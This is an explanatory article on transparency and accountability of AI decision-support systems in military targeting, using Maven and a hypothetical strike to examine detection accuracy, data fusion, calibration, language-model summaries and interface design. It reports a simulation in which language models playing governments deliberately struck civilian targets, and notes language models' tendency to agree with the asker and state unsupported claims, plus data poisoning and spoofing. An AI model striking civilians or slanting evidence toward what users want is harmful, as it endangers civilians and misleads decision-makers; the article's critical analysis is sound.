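# Transparency and accountability of AI decision-support systems in military command

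## What is an AI decision-support system, and what would make it transparent?

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to turn data into assessments, predictions or recommendations that inform a person's decision. Armed forces use them for supply, maintenance, planning operations and choosing targets. Transparency matters most in targeting, because a wrong output can lead to an attack on the wrong building.

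In a hypothetical case, an officer on the night shift at a headquarters is looking at a digital map. A building at the edge of a town is outlined in red and labelled "probable command post, 87%". Below the label are a forecast that the occupants will leave before dawn and a proposal to drop one guided bomb from an aircraft that has fuel for nine more minutes overhead. Her commander has delegated the decision to her. She can approve the strike, refuse it, or ask for more time, in which case the aircraft will probably have to leave before she decides.

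### Decision aids and autonomous weapons

Arthur Holland Michel's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines a decision-support system as a computerised tool that helps people make complex decisions, either by presenting relevant information or by proposing ways to reach a goal. A car's navigation app fits this definition. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts military systems by whether they describe what is there, predict what will happen or prescribe what to do, though many do more than one of these. The officer's screen does all three, describing a "command post", predicting a departure before dawn and prescribing a bomb. The Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built platform in every United States combatant command, also combines functions.

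The officer's system differs from an autonomous weapon in that the bomb stays on the aircraft if she leaves her desk. An autonomous weapon, as the ICRC defines it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, so once someone had activated it, it could strike the building with nobody at the desk. Directive 3000.09, the United States Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, covers such weapons. The two technologies share parts. Holland Michel points out that the software that recognises a target for a human user could do the same in an autonomous weapon.

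Computer decision aids date from the 1970s. In that decade they relied heavily on intricate decision trees, according to Wood, Robbins and colleagues in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). With machine learning, developers train software on data instead of writing its rules by hand. This lets the software handle material like drone video and intercepted calls, but makes it harder to say why it produced a particular output.

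### What the officer needs to know

To decide well, the officer has to know what is going on, which researchers on human performance call situation awareness. Mica Endsley defined the term in 1988 and built a full model around it in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). Situation awareness has three levels, which *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997) illustrates with examples from air combat. Level 1 is perception, such as a pilot noticing other aircraft, mountains and warning lights. Level 2 is comprehension, or working out what those things mean for the pilot's goals, such as what enemy aircraft in a certain formation are trying to do. Level 3 is projection, the ability to anticipate what comes next, such as how those aircraft will attack.

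For the building on the map, level 1 would be the vehicles parked outside, the aerials on the roof and the people going in and out. Level 2 is the judgement that these add up to a command post. Level 3 includes the predicted departure before dawn and what a bomb would do to the houses next door. The screen gives the officer level 2 and part of level 3, but almost nothing of level 1. Endsley describes comprehension as a synthesis of things already perceived, so a person who receives only the conclusion has little to test it against.

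There are still good reasons to give an officer conclusions. Endsley and Jones stress that people have limited attention and working memory, and that attending to one thing reduces awareness of another. In a review of airline accidents involving pilot error, Endsley traced 31% to poor situation awareness caused by attention problems in acquiring data. An officer shown every vehicle sighting and intercept would probably do worse than one shown a summary.

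The map is a standard military tool called a common operating picture ("common operational picture" in American doctrine), a shared display of friendly, enemy and civilian objects on which a headquarters works. *Defense COPs out to UDOP* (Nextgov, 2003) gives the Defense Department's definition as "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command". But an official in the same article said the goal was for everybody to understand what was happening, which is different from giving everybody the same view. Sõnaveeb's *COP*, an entry in an Estonian database of military terms, lists the American wording alongside a second definition, a picture that draws on common data but suits each user's needs. With such tailoring, the officer and her legal adviser may be looking at the same building on different screens, with different details, and neither may know what the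 other can see.

### How a building becomes a target

The red outline ought to come near the end of a longer process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), set out the American version as a targeting cycle of six phases, some of which can run at the same time:

1. The commander states objectives, priorities and limits.
2. Staff identify, develop and prioritise possible targets.
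3. Staff work out which weapons or other means would have the desired effect, and estimate the collateral damage.
4. The commander decides, and forces receive their assignments.
5. Units plan the mission and carry it out.
6. Staff assess the result, which feeds the next round.

Much of the checking happens in phase 2. An analyst opens an electronic folder for the building and collects the intelligence, planning and legal information there. If the commander sees a high risk that staff have misidentified the building, or that civilians use it as well as fighters, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. Vetting is optional because doing it for every target would strain the agencies and leave too little attention for the risky cases. The agencies' answer clarifies the risk and uncertainty but does not bind the commander, and the Joint Chiefs state explicitly that the agencies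 do not share in the risk of a strike by giving it. Next, in validation, a board or similar body checks whether the target fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). Separately, staff keep a no-strike list of places such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

Several people contribute to a decision like the officer's. The analyst supplies the evidence and should know its weak points. The operator works the software and, in the invented case, is the officer herself. The legal adviser (in the US, the staff judge advocate) advises on the law and the rules of engagement but does not make the decision. The commander sets the guidance and either approves targets or delegates that power.

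If the officer had days to spare, her colleagues would all have worked on the target, in what is called deliberate targeting. She has nine minutes, so this is dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that come up during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. According to the Joint Chiefs, the same general standards apply, but staff may have described the target in less detail before the strike. The officer therefore depends most on her screen when her colleagues have had the least time to check what it shows.

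### Three kinds of transparency

Someone who says the system should be "transparent" could mean at least three things, and a system can easily have one without the others.

| Kind | Who needs it | When | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator transparency:** what the system shows its user about its inputs, reasoning, uncertainty and limits | Operator, analyst, legal adviser, commander | At the time of decision | What does this output rest on, and how could it be wrong? |
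| **Traceability:** the ability to reconstruct which data, model version and people produced a decision | Investigators, military lawyers, engineers, the chain of command | Afterwards, sometimes years afterwards | How did this decision come about, and where did the error enter? |
| **Public disclosure:** what armed forces tell legislators, courts and the public about a system and its use | Legislators, courts, journalists, people who live where the forces operate | Before a system enters service, during its use and after an incident | What is this system, what is it for, and what has come of using it? |

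A system can have traceability but lack operator transparency. Suppose that the 87% rests on satellite images eleven days old, and that the label the model ranked second for the building was "clinic". The system logs both facts but does not show them on the screen. An investigator could find the weakness from the log in an afternoon, but the officer could not have found it in nine minutes, and a later finding would not help anyone who was in the building.

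Suppose the screen now shows her the date of the images and the word "clinic", but nobody can save what she saw, and engineers replace the model the following week. She may well make a better decision. If it still goes wrong, she can offer an inquiry only her memory, and the engineers can't re-run the model to see whether it makes the same mistake elsewhere.

Her defence ministry may have published the system's name, its supplier, its cost and an assurance that a human being always decides. Even if all of this were true, it would not help the officer or the investigator. The system could equally have a good display and a complete log that are both kept secret, so that a legislator who asks how many strikes began with such a label gets no answer.

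Different bodies press for different items on this list. The ICRC asks that users be able to understand and challenge outputs, which is operator transparency. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, advises units to appoint an officer to document system flaws and user mistakes, modeled on the mishap reports the services already keep. This supports traceability, though a file of known flaws does not give the full history of a decision. Nadibaidze and colleagues encountered the lack of public disclosure in their own research. They write that without privileged access, it is difficult to identify the precise role of a system in a particular use of force.

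### Why a person's approval does not settle the matter

The software's choices matter even when an officer makes the final decision. By the time she looks at the screen, it has passed over many other buildings and outlined this one, selected the images that count as evidence, kept one label and dropped the rest, and matched a weapon to the target. She can refuse the strike, but refusing won't show her the labels the software dropped or the real command post three streets away that it never marked.

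Systems have filtered people in this way as well as buildings. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe Skynet, a programme of the United States National Security Agency that reportedly scored people in Pakistan on their phone metadata to find couriers for terrorist organisations. Going through millions of phone and travel records by hand would have taken too long, so a score could largely determine which people analysts noticed. The scores reportedly informed drone strikes, although Nadibaidze and colleagues add that such programmes were probably only one part of how targets were identified.

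Holland Michel worries about a single system taking over several steps that different people used to handle. One person might have classified the building, another estimated the damage and a third chosen the weapon, and someone could have objected at each stage. If a system merges those steps into a single output, the officer has only one judgement left to make, which is whether to trust the system. That judgement becomes harder as the system merges more steps. The ICRC calls the danger a "rubber stamp", and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes it worse.

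Endsley and Jones cite a 1993 study by Kaempf, Wolf and Miller of 183 decisions by tactical commanders. In 95% of them, the commanders recognised the kind of situation they were in, mostly by matching its features to situations they already knew, and a response followed from that. They seldom laid out alternatives and compared them. If the officer decides in the same way, she has made most of her decision once she accepts the words "command post", before she presses the approve button. This extrapolates from an old study that did not involve software that supplies the label, but it seems reasonable. Nadibaidze and colleagues also cite an estimate that intelligence staff perform 85 to 90% of targeting, which again puts most of the work before the final approval. They conclude that having a human "in the loop" does not guarantee any particular quality of human judgement.

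### The case for the software

Defenders of these systems can answer that commanders have never had an unfiltered view of the battlefield. Endsley and Jones report that in the 1991 Gulf War, the command centre had equipment to handle over 700,000 phone calls and 152,000 messages a day. No commander reads that many messages, so someone else selects what the commander sees, and that person may be tired, frightened or working from outdated information. Software does not get tired, and it can check every proposed target against the no-strike list.

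Humanitarian law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to avoid civilian harm and to assess the information available from all sources. The ICRC accepts that tools which collect and analyse more information more quickly may help people do both and may reduce the risk to civilians. Holland Michel cites an experiment in which a planning aid cut one process from 16 hours to 20 minutes.

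The ICRC says only that these systems "may" help protect civilians, and the planning experiment is evidence about time rather than civilian deaths. Saving time protects civilians only if staff use it for checking, and a headquarters could equally use it for more strikes. The ICRC also notes that deliberately slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. CSET adds that better software can't remove the uncertainty in some questions, such as what the enemy will do next.

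The point about filtering is stronger, and it changes what we should require of the software. If selection is unavoidable, we should compare the program's selection with one made by staff. The officer can telephone an analyst and ask why he thinks the building is a command post, how old his pictures are and what else it might be. She can get this information from the program only if its designers have built it to provide accurate answers. The ICRC's own proposals come close to this. It wants systems that let users cross-check an output against another source, allow for the limits of the technology, and leave people enough time to deliberate and the practical ability to disregard its recommendations.

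## How do sensor data become a recommendation?

In the invented case, the officer's screen showed neither the age of the images nor the second-ranked label, "clinic". Such details can disappear anywhere between the sensor and the screen, because most steps pass on less information than they receive.

The Maven Smart System is the best documented system of this kind. It is easily confused with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, whose first product was computer vision software that recognises objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform that shows those detections alongside many other kinds of data, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Much of what the public knows about both comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* appeared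 in 2026. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) notes that armed forces publish few technical details of their planning systems, so for some steps we know what Maven does but not what data it stores.

### Collection

A satellite photographs the town on a clear morning. The image file records the time, the place and the name of the sensor. The record of that moment will never be more complete than at this stage.

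In 2024, the version of Maven at Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. People in industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The platform combines data such as drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists other possible inputs to a decision-support system, including weather reports, the positions of friendly units, social media and military chat channels.

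Sensors collect more data than people can review by hand. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that staff used to spend 97% of their time assembling the data and 3% analysing it.

Collection fails for ordinary reasons, such as cloud over the town, a bad satellite angle, or a gap of a week and a half before anyone photographs the place again. The image shows the building on only one morning, so anyone who uses it later has to make an assumption about the days in between. They will know they are making that assumption only if the date stays attached to the image.

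### Detection

Next, computer vision searches the image. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, took over this part of Maven in January 2023. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described the process in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. People label objects in many images, developers use those images to build a model, and the model detects objects in new images. A single algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. Pierson, NGA's former director for analysis, writes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that images of things that are not targets are often as important as images of targets.

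In an early trial in the summer of 2020, a program scanned satellite pictures and found a decommissioned tank. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps confirmed that it was a tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher (OODA Loop, *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven*, 2024).

The model takes in an image of the officer's building and returns a box with a label and a score. A typical classifier computes a score for every label on its list. If the program passes on only the highest-scoring label, "clinic" is dropped before anyone sees it. A model with no label for "school" can't return that label at all. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven platform, reports that users can select which algorithms to run on the data. What a detection means therefore depends partly on which algorithm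 and version produced it, and later users may never learn this.

*Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven's early mistakes included labelling clouds as flying school buses in Somalia in 2017 and trees as people in Afghanistan a year later. But the software also caught things that people missed or were slow to spot. Just before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of the book, describes a raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

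### How often is a detection right?

Published figures are few and hard to compare. The oldest comes from Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which relays press reports from the first combat trials. The most cited are Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeated in 2026. The rest come from the two reviews of Manson's book.

| Date and conditions | Reported result | Source |
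|---|---|---|
| One week into combat trials in the Middle East, drone video, around the end of 2017 | About 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and building types | Trajectory Magazine |
| Early use in Somalia, drone video | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Pentagon data published in 2024 | About 60% overall, below 30% in conditions such as bad weather; human analysts 84% | Military Times |
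| Models moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines, date not given | Success rate fell from 70% to 30% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Ukraine, long after Maven's deployment there | Ten incorrect detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

None of these accounts explains exactly what it counts, and "accuracy" can mean either the share of real tanks that the software finds or the share of its boxes that contain a tank. Software that put a box around everything would find every tank, but most of its boxes would be wrong. This may be why one account of Maven's first months gives 80% accuracy while another has it wrong more than half the time, though the two also describe different places.

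An officer looking at a box needs to know what share of boxes are correct. The figure from Ukraine is the closest to that measure. At that rate, the system would draw about fifty false boxes over a town of five square kilometres.

No newer official rate appears to be public. In a May 2025 speech, Whitworth (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025) spoke of millions of detections a day and an 80% improvement in latency, the delay before a model returns a result. He called speed of inference the best measure of how the agency's year was going. CSIS writes that "by all accounts" the platform's performance has improved dramatically since a 2024 assessment, but it gives no detection rate. The 60% figure is probably out of date, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

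Pierson, who wants intelligence agencies to use far more computer vision, describes models that outperform human-only workflows, but Pentagon data showed that models did not yet do so at identifying objects. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, makes the more modest claim that algorithms can work at a larger scale than people but are not necessarily more accurate. Pierson also notes that an analyst can often make do with the label "tank", whereas targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. The finer labels this requires are hard to obtain and go out of date as the enemy modifies its equipment.

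### Matching with stored records

A detection starts as a box on an image. The system converts the box to coordinates and looks for existing records of the same building, such as older intelligence reports or an entry on the no-strike list. If it finds a match, it combines the detection and the existing record into one entry.

Both halves of that process can go wrong. If a health ministry registered the clinic at its front gate, sixty metres from the building's centre, the software may find no match, and the map then shows no protected status for the officer's building. The match may also be correct but the record old, as preliminary findings suggest happened before the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Some records never arrive. In the two military processes that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined, ammunition resupply and the planning of air missions, individual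 units kept much of the necessary data in slides and home-made spreadsheets.

Matching tends to lose the age of a fact. A file shows when someone last saved it, but the officer needs to know when someone last checked the fact. If a clerk corrects a spelling mistake in a ten-year-old entry, the entry looks new.

### Data fusion and Bayes' rule

Data fusion means combining reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate. Bayes' rule, the standard mathematics for this, gives the probability that a building is military (M) once a sensor has raised an alarm (A):

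P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) ÷ [P(A | M) × P(M) + P(A | not M) × P(not M)]

P(M), the base rate, is the share of buildings that are military. P(A | M) is the share of military buildings that the sensor flags, and P(A | not M) is the share of civilian buildings that it flags.

In an invented example, a town and its surroundings contain 10,000 buildings, of which enemy forces use 200. An image detector finds 90% of the military buildings and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800. It therefore raises 180 true alarms and 490 false ones, so only 27% of its alarms are right. The false alarms outnumber the true ones because civilian buildings are so much more common.

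If a second sensor, such as a receiver that picks up military radio signals, has the same rates and its errors are independent of the first's, it confirms 162 of the 180 true alarms and about 24.5 of the 490 false ones. Of the 186.5 buildings that both sensors flag, 162 are military. This raises the share to 87%, the figure on the officer's screen.

Now suppose the second report came from an analyst at another headquarters instead of a radio receiver. The analyst looked at the same satellite image, relied on the same detection and wrote "possible command post" in a report, which then entered the officer's system as human intelligence. The screen shows two sources, but the probability remains 27%, because the analyst would have written "command post" whether or not the detection was right. Only provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and how it changed on the way,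 would let the officer tell the two situations apart.

Real sources usually fall between these extremes. A clinic with a generator, a radio mast and vehicles coming and going might trigger false alarms from both a camera and a radio receiver for the same reason. If the second sensor confirmed half of the first one's false alarms instead of 5%, the combined figure would be 40%. The base rate matters just as much. With 20 military buildings in the area instead of 200, two fully independent alarms would give 39%. Requiring two alarms also means missing 38 of the 200 military buildings, compared with 20 for the image detector alone.

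Maven may not perform any such calculation. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven fuses everything into "a single visualization tool" (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Fusion here may only mean putting the sources on one map. In that case the officer has to combine them herself, and two icons over one building will look to her like two independent pieces of evidence.

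### When a confidence score is a probability

The 87% in the example is a probability because we worked it out from known counts. The score that a detector attaches to a box is produced differently. A typical classifier computes a raw value for each label, then rescales the values to add up to one. The results look like probabilities, but the rescaling doesn't ensure that labels scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

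To find out whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right, engineers have to check many outputs with scores near 0.9 against the truth and count how many are right. If about 90% are, and scores at other levels match their measured accuracy equally well, the system is well calibrated. If not, engineers can often adjust the scores to match the measured accuracy. The adjustment then holds for conditions like those of the test.

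A change in the base rate alone can make a confidence figure wrong. Suppose engineers tested the hypothetical detector on 200 buildings, half of them military. It would raise 90 true alarms and 5 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be right, and the engineers could accurately print "95%" next to each. In the town, where a much smaller share of the buildings is military, only 27% of its alarms are right, even though its error rates are the same.

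Error rates usually change as well. The models whose success rate fell to 30% in the Philippines had learned to find people against dusty yellow ground but then had to find them against thick green jungle. In Ukraine, the algorithms were less accurate in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Soldiers also cause such errors deliberately by using camouflage. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged.

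A drop in accuracy would do less harm if the confidence scores dropped with it, but they may not. Military Times reports that an experimental US Air Force targeting program in 2021 was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, with a stated confidence of 90%. General Daniel Simpson, who described the program, attributed the errors to the wrong training data. The case shows that confidence scores can be far higher than accuracy, but it is one official's summary of one experimental program and doesn't establish how well Maven's scores are calibrated.

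Retraining can repair a model. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how the team supporting Ukraine gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain algorithms overnight. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with developers to improve it. In both cases, people spotted the problem first. Pierson adds that classification rules often keep developers from seeing the data they need, and that approval processes tend to freeze a model while conditions change.

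The test conditions are as important as the score, but they are seldom reported with it. NGA has begun to record some of them. Whitworth announced in 2025 that the agency had developed criteria for a "model card", a short document that typically sets out what a model is for and how it performs, and had accredited two models. Even when a score is well calibrated, the officer has little guidance on what an 87% permits her to do. Pierson writes that there is limited doctrine for handling confidence scores, or for how uncertainty and error carry through from one product to the next. She regards this mainly as an obstacle to adoption, because units without rules fall back on checking by hand.

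### From the map to the weapon

The building now appears on the officer's map. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS has seen, describes a "live, synchronized view of the Battlespace". Synchronised here means that all users see the same update at once, but the items on the map can still differ in age by days. An outline drawn from an old image looks as sharp as one drawn from live video.

The display also changes who looks at the data. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explains that Cukor wanted to bypass the intelligence staff and deliver AI directly to the people running operations. This avoids the delays that had frustrated him in Iraq and Afghanistan, but it can also remove the person most likely to know that a particular source has been wrong before.

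According to Klare, commanders can then have the system generate target lists by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Public accounts don't explain how it weighs importance against certainty, which can change the ranking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software multiplies a target's importance by the probability that it is real. A command post worth 10 points at 27% scores 2.7, while a supply truck worth 2 points at 87% scores 1.74, so the command post ranks first even though it is probably not real. That ranking could be sensible for deciding what to investigate but terrible for deciding what to bomb. An officer who receives only the ranking can't tell whether importance or probability put the command post first.

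The last calculation pairs the target with a weapon. It takes the target's position and the location, fuel and armament of friendly units, and produces a ranked set of options. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares the options by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike and watches the result on the same platform. CSIS notes that the interface also brings in information on civilian populations but does not say whether this affects the ranking. Friendly positions can be out of date, and people can walk into the street after the estimate is made. The greater risk may be that the screen shows measurements and inferences alike as numbers. The aircraft's remaining fuel can be measured, but the building's identity is inferred from all the earlier steps.

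After an attack, the chain begins again. Klare writes that the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. A damage report can confirm that a bomb destroyed a building without showing that the building was a command post. If the file then lists it as "command post, destroyed", a mistaken identification is stored and can be used in the next match.

### Text written by a language model

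Since late 2024, Maven has also included a large language model, software trained on huge amounts of text to generate answers in ordinary language. Palantir's documentation lists tools for analysing uploaded documents and building interactive assistants. A former Maven technology chief at NGA told Manson that such models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions or develop courses of action.

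Accounts of the model's role in targeting differ. Military Times reports that it ranks targets semi-autonomously and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Manson is more cautious. According to GZERO Media (2026), she says that language models speed up the process around finding targets but do not find them, and that this speedup raised capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. These accounts are compatible if the model works mainly on detections that other software has already made.

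Such a model might take in the detection, the old file and the intercepts and give the officer one sentence: "Activity at the site is consistent with a battalion command post." The sentence is easy to read and may be true, but it omits the date of the images, the number of separate sources, the score, and the fact that the same activity is consistent with a clinic. Language models can also state things that appear in none of their inputs, and Manson points to their tendency to agree with the person asking. An officer who asks why the building is a command post may therefore get a more persuasive case for that label than the evidence supports.

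*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how language models choose targets when they can act for themselves. In each simulation, one model ran all six fictional countries in an air conflict over 14 turns. On each turn, a country could pick up to three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to strikes on military targets, civilian targets, and dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants. Drinkall ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, divided evenly between settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

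| Model | Civilian targets struck per simulation (95% confidence interval) | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 66.7% | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | about a third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | 16.7% | 14.77 |

Every model deliberately attacked civilian objects in some runs, which breaks the rule of distinction in humanitarian law. Only LLaMA and Gemini showed a statistically significant difference from each other in the number of civilian strikes. The models did not differ significantly on dual-use targets, which can be lawful to attack. Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths based on past attacks, ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The models chose more harmful strikes as the conflict went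 on, with the average rising from 16.5 expected deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

These numbers don't measure Maven's error rate, because the models played governments, while a model in Maven assists staff who decide what to attack. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression. Six countries could each take up to three actions in each of 14 turns, so a simulation allowed at most 252 actions. LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes were about 1.4% of that maximum, and a larger share of the actual total if countries took fewer than three actions a turn. The study had no human comparison group and used ordinary commercial models without military adaptation. It did not test Anthropic's Claude, the model that Maven has used.

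The finding that different models behave differently in the same situation probably does transfer. This matters in practice because Maven's model is due to change. After a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their work for it. Anthropic is challenging that decision in court, and CSIS writes that it is unclear which models will follow. The officer's screen could look the same after the replacement, while the summaries and rankings on it come from a model that behaves differently.

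### Deliberate interference

An enemy can also deliberately make the chain fail. Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data so that the model later misreads certain inputs. Spoofing means feeding false inputs to a working system's sensors, such as a decoy vehicle or a false position signal. In either case, the software may run normally and return a high score.

Fusion protects against this only if the enemy has to fool each source separately. A good decoy looks right to a camera and also gives off the expected heat or radio signals, so the sensors make the same error and the second alarm no longer justifies raising the probability from 27% to 87%. Poisoned data can have a similar effect if several models have learned from the same images. The number of models that agree is then a poor guide to whether they are right, and someone has to know what the models have in common.

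### NATO's version and Ukraine's Delta

Kraus reports that NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in the spring of 2025. Little is public about how it differs from the American one, but an alliance adds another step at which information can be lost. Probasco found that the American platform can restrict data and change the display according to a user's role or clearance, which helped NATO members join an exercise in 2023. An allied officer may therefore receive the label on a building without the image it is based on. The American platform also has a language-model tool that helps staff with the rules on what they may share with foreign partners.

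Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place Ukraine's Delta system in the same family as Maven because both draw intelligence from many sources to support military decisions, though they stress that the two differ substantially. Ukrainian forces have also received Maven's output. From 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps sent them "points of interest", a name chosen to avoid the word "targets". According to Kraus, these packages often contained an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The Ukrainians could tell from the time stamp how old the information was. Kraus mentions no confidence score or alternative label, so to find out what else the object might be, they would have had to ask the Americans or take another look.

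## What can the system show the person who must decide?

Designers could restore much of the missing information to the officer's screen, including the date of the images and the label "clinic". Showing why the model selected "command post" is harder, because software can generate a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model produced that output.

### The agent transparency model

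A US Army Research Laboratory framework, set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), sorts what an interface can show about an "agent" into three levels. An agent here is software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence. Level 1 covers the agent's goals, current state and proposed action. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it worked under. Level 3 covers what it predicts will happen, including the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

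The framework borrows its levels from Endsley's model of situation awareness, but Endsley describes what a person knows about the world, while Chen and colleagues describe what an interface reveals about the agent. An officer could therefore understand the software very well and still know little about the building. Endsley's levels also build on one another, whereas a 2018 update to the Army's framework, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, calls its levels independent, so a designer could show levels 1 and 3 and leave out level 2.

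For the invented building, the screen might read as follows.

| Level | What the screen would say |
|---|---|
| 1: goal, current state, proposed action | Task: find command posts near the bridge. Proposal: strike this building with one guided bomb from the aircraft overhead, which has fuel for nine minutes. Last satellite image: 11 days ago. No live video. |
| 2: reasons and constraints | Label: command post. Second label: clinic. For: roof aerials and parked vehicles (satellite image, 11 days ago); military radio signals (receiver, last night). Against: a patrol four days ago saw families going in. Constraints: strike before dawn, using only aircraft already overhead. No-strike list: no match, but there is an entry for a clinic 60 metres away. Not checked: whether that entry refers to this building; who is in the houses next door tonight. |
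| 3: predictions and uncertainty | Chance that this is a command post: 40 to 87%. The lower figure applies if a generator and radio mast at a clinic could have set off both sensors. Occupants likely to leave before dawn (low confidence). Blast likely to damage two houses; number of people inside unknown. |

Most of this can be shown without understanding how a neural network works. The dates, the patrol report and the no-strike entry are ordinary records, which the system can show if it has kept them linked to the building. The second label comes from scores the detector already computes. Only the range takes real analysis, because someone has to work out whether the same problem could cause errors in both sensors.

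The line about constraints can change the decision. The 2018 update gives the example of an agent that reports it has planned around constraints x, y and z. The operator, who has intelligence reports that the agent lacks, knows that z no longer matters and tells it to plan again. Similarly, the officer may know that a surveillance drone will arrive in twenty minutes. If the screen shows that the software considered only aircraft already overhead, she can see that waiting for the drone was not among its options.

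*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a similar disclosure in an imagined case. A target is about to move, so an analyst asks for new options using only the forces already in place. The system offers one, reports that the available bomb has a larger blast radius, and gives a new estimate of civilian harm. The commander and the legal adviser can then weigh that harm against the risk that the target escapes.

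Chen and colleagues accept that showing more information means more work for the operator, and they suggest that levels 1 and 3 may be enough when time is short. That seems reasonable for one of their examples, a robot that carries supplies for soldiers who can see the ground it is crossing. It is a poor rule for the officer, because the clinic, the patrol report and the unchecked list entry are all in level 2. A forecast of what the bomb will do to a command post is of little use if the building isn't a command post. If she has time to read only three lines, they should probably give the contrary evidence, the age of the image and what nobody has checked.

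### Displaying uncertainty

Chen and colleagues reviewed research on how to present uncertainty and found it "anything but clear", but they still draw some advice from it. Bare probabilities confuse people, so designers should consider ranges, and pictures are easier to compare than numbers. People especially misjudge extreme probabilities. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Colour can show how far to rely on a source. For example, an image's entry can turn from green to yellow to red as it ages, although someone has to decide how old the image must be before its entry turns red.

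They also advise presenting military outcomes as chances of success instead of chances of failure, because people take bigger risks when they see a choice as one between losses. Designers should be wary of applying this advice to a target's identity. "87% command post" and "13% something else, possibly a clinic" give the same probability, but only the second wording names the possible error. A display can show both by adding one line.

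Chen and colleagues describe an experimental icon that packs five kinds of evidence about risk and trust into panels, colours and positions. They warn that users would need a long time to learn it, and that two nearly identical versions could mean different things.

Chen and colleagues want operators to accept correct advice and override wrong advice. A transparent display should therefore lower the officer's trust in an unreliable system, not raise trust across the board. It takes experiments to find out whether people respond this way.

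### How explanation methods work

Level 2 requires reasons, which nobody can read directly from the millions of numbers inside a neural network. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two obstacles. Some systems are opaque in practice. An expert could understand them given enough time, but they have too many connections, or developers retrain them before anyone finishes the review. Others are opaque in principle because nobody can say what their internal layers mean. Engineers have therefore developed methods that partly explain an output, though each answers a narrower question than why the system produced it.

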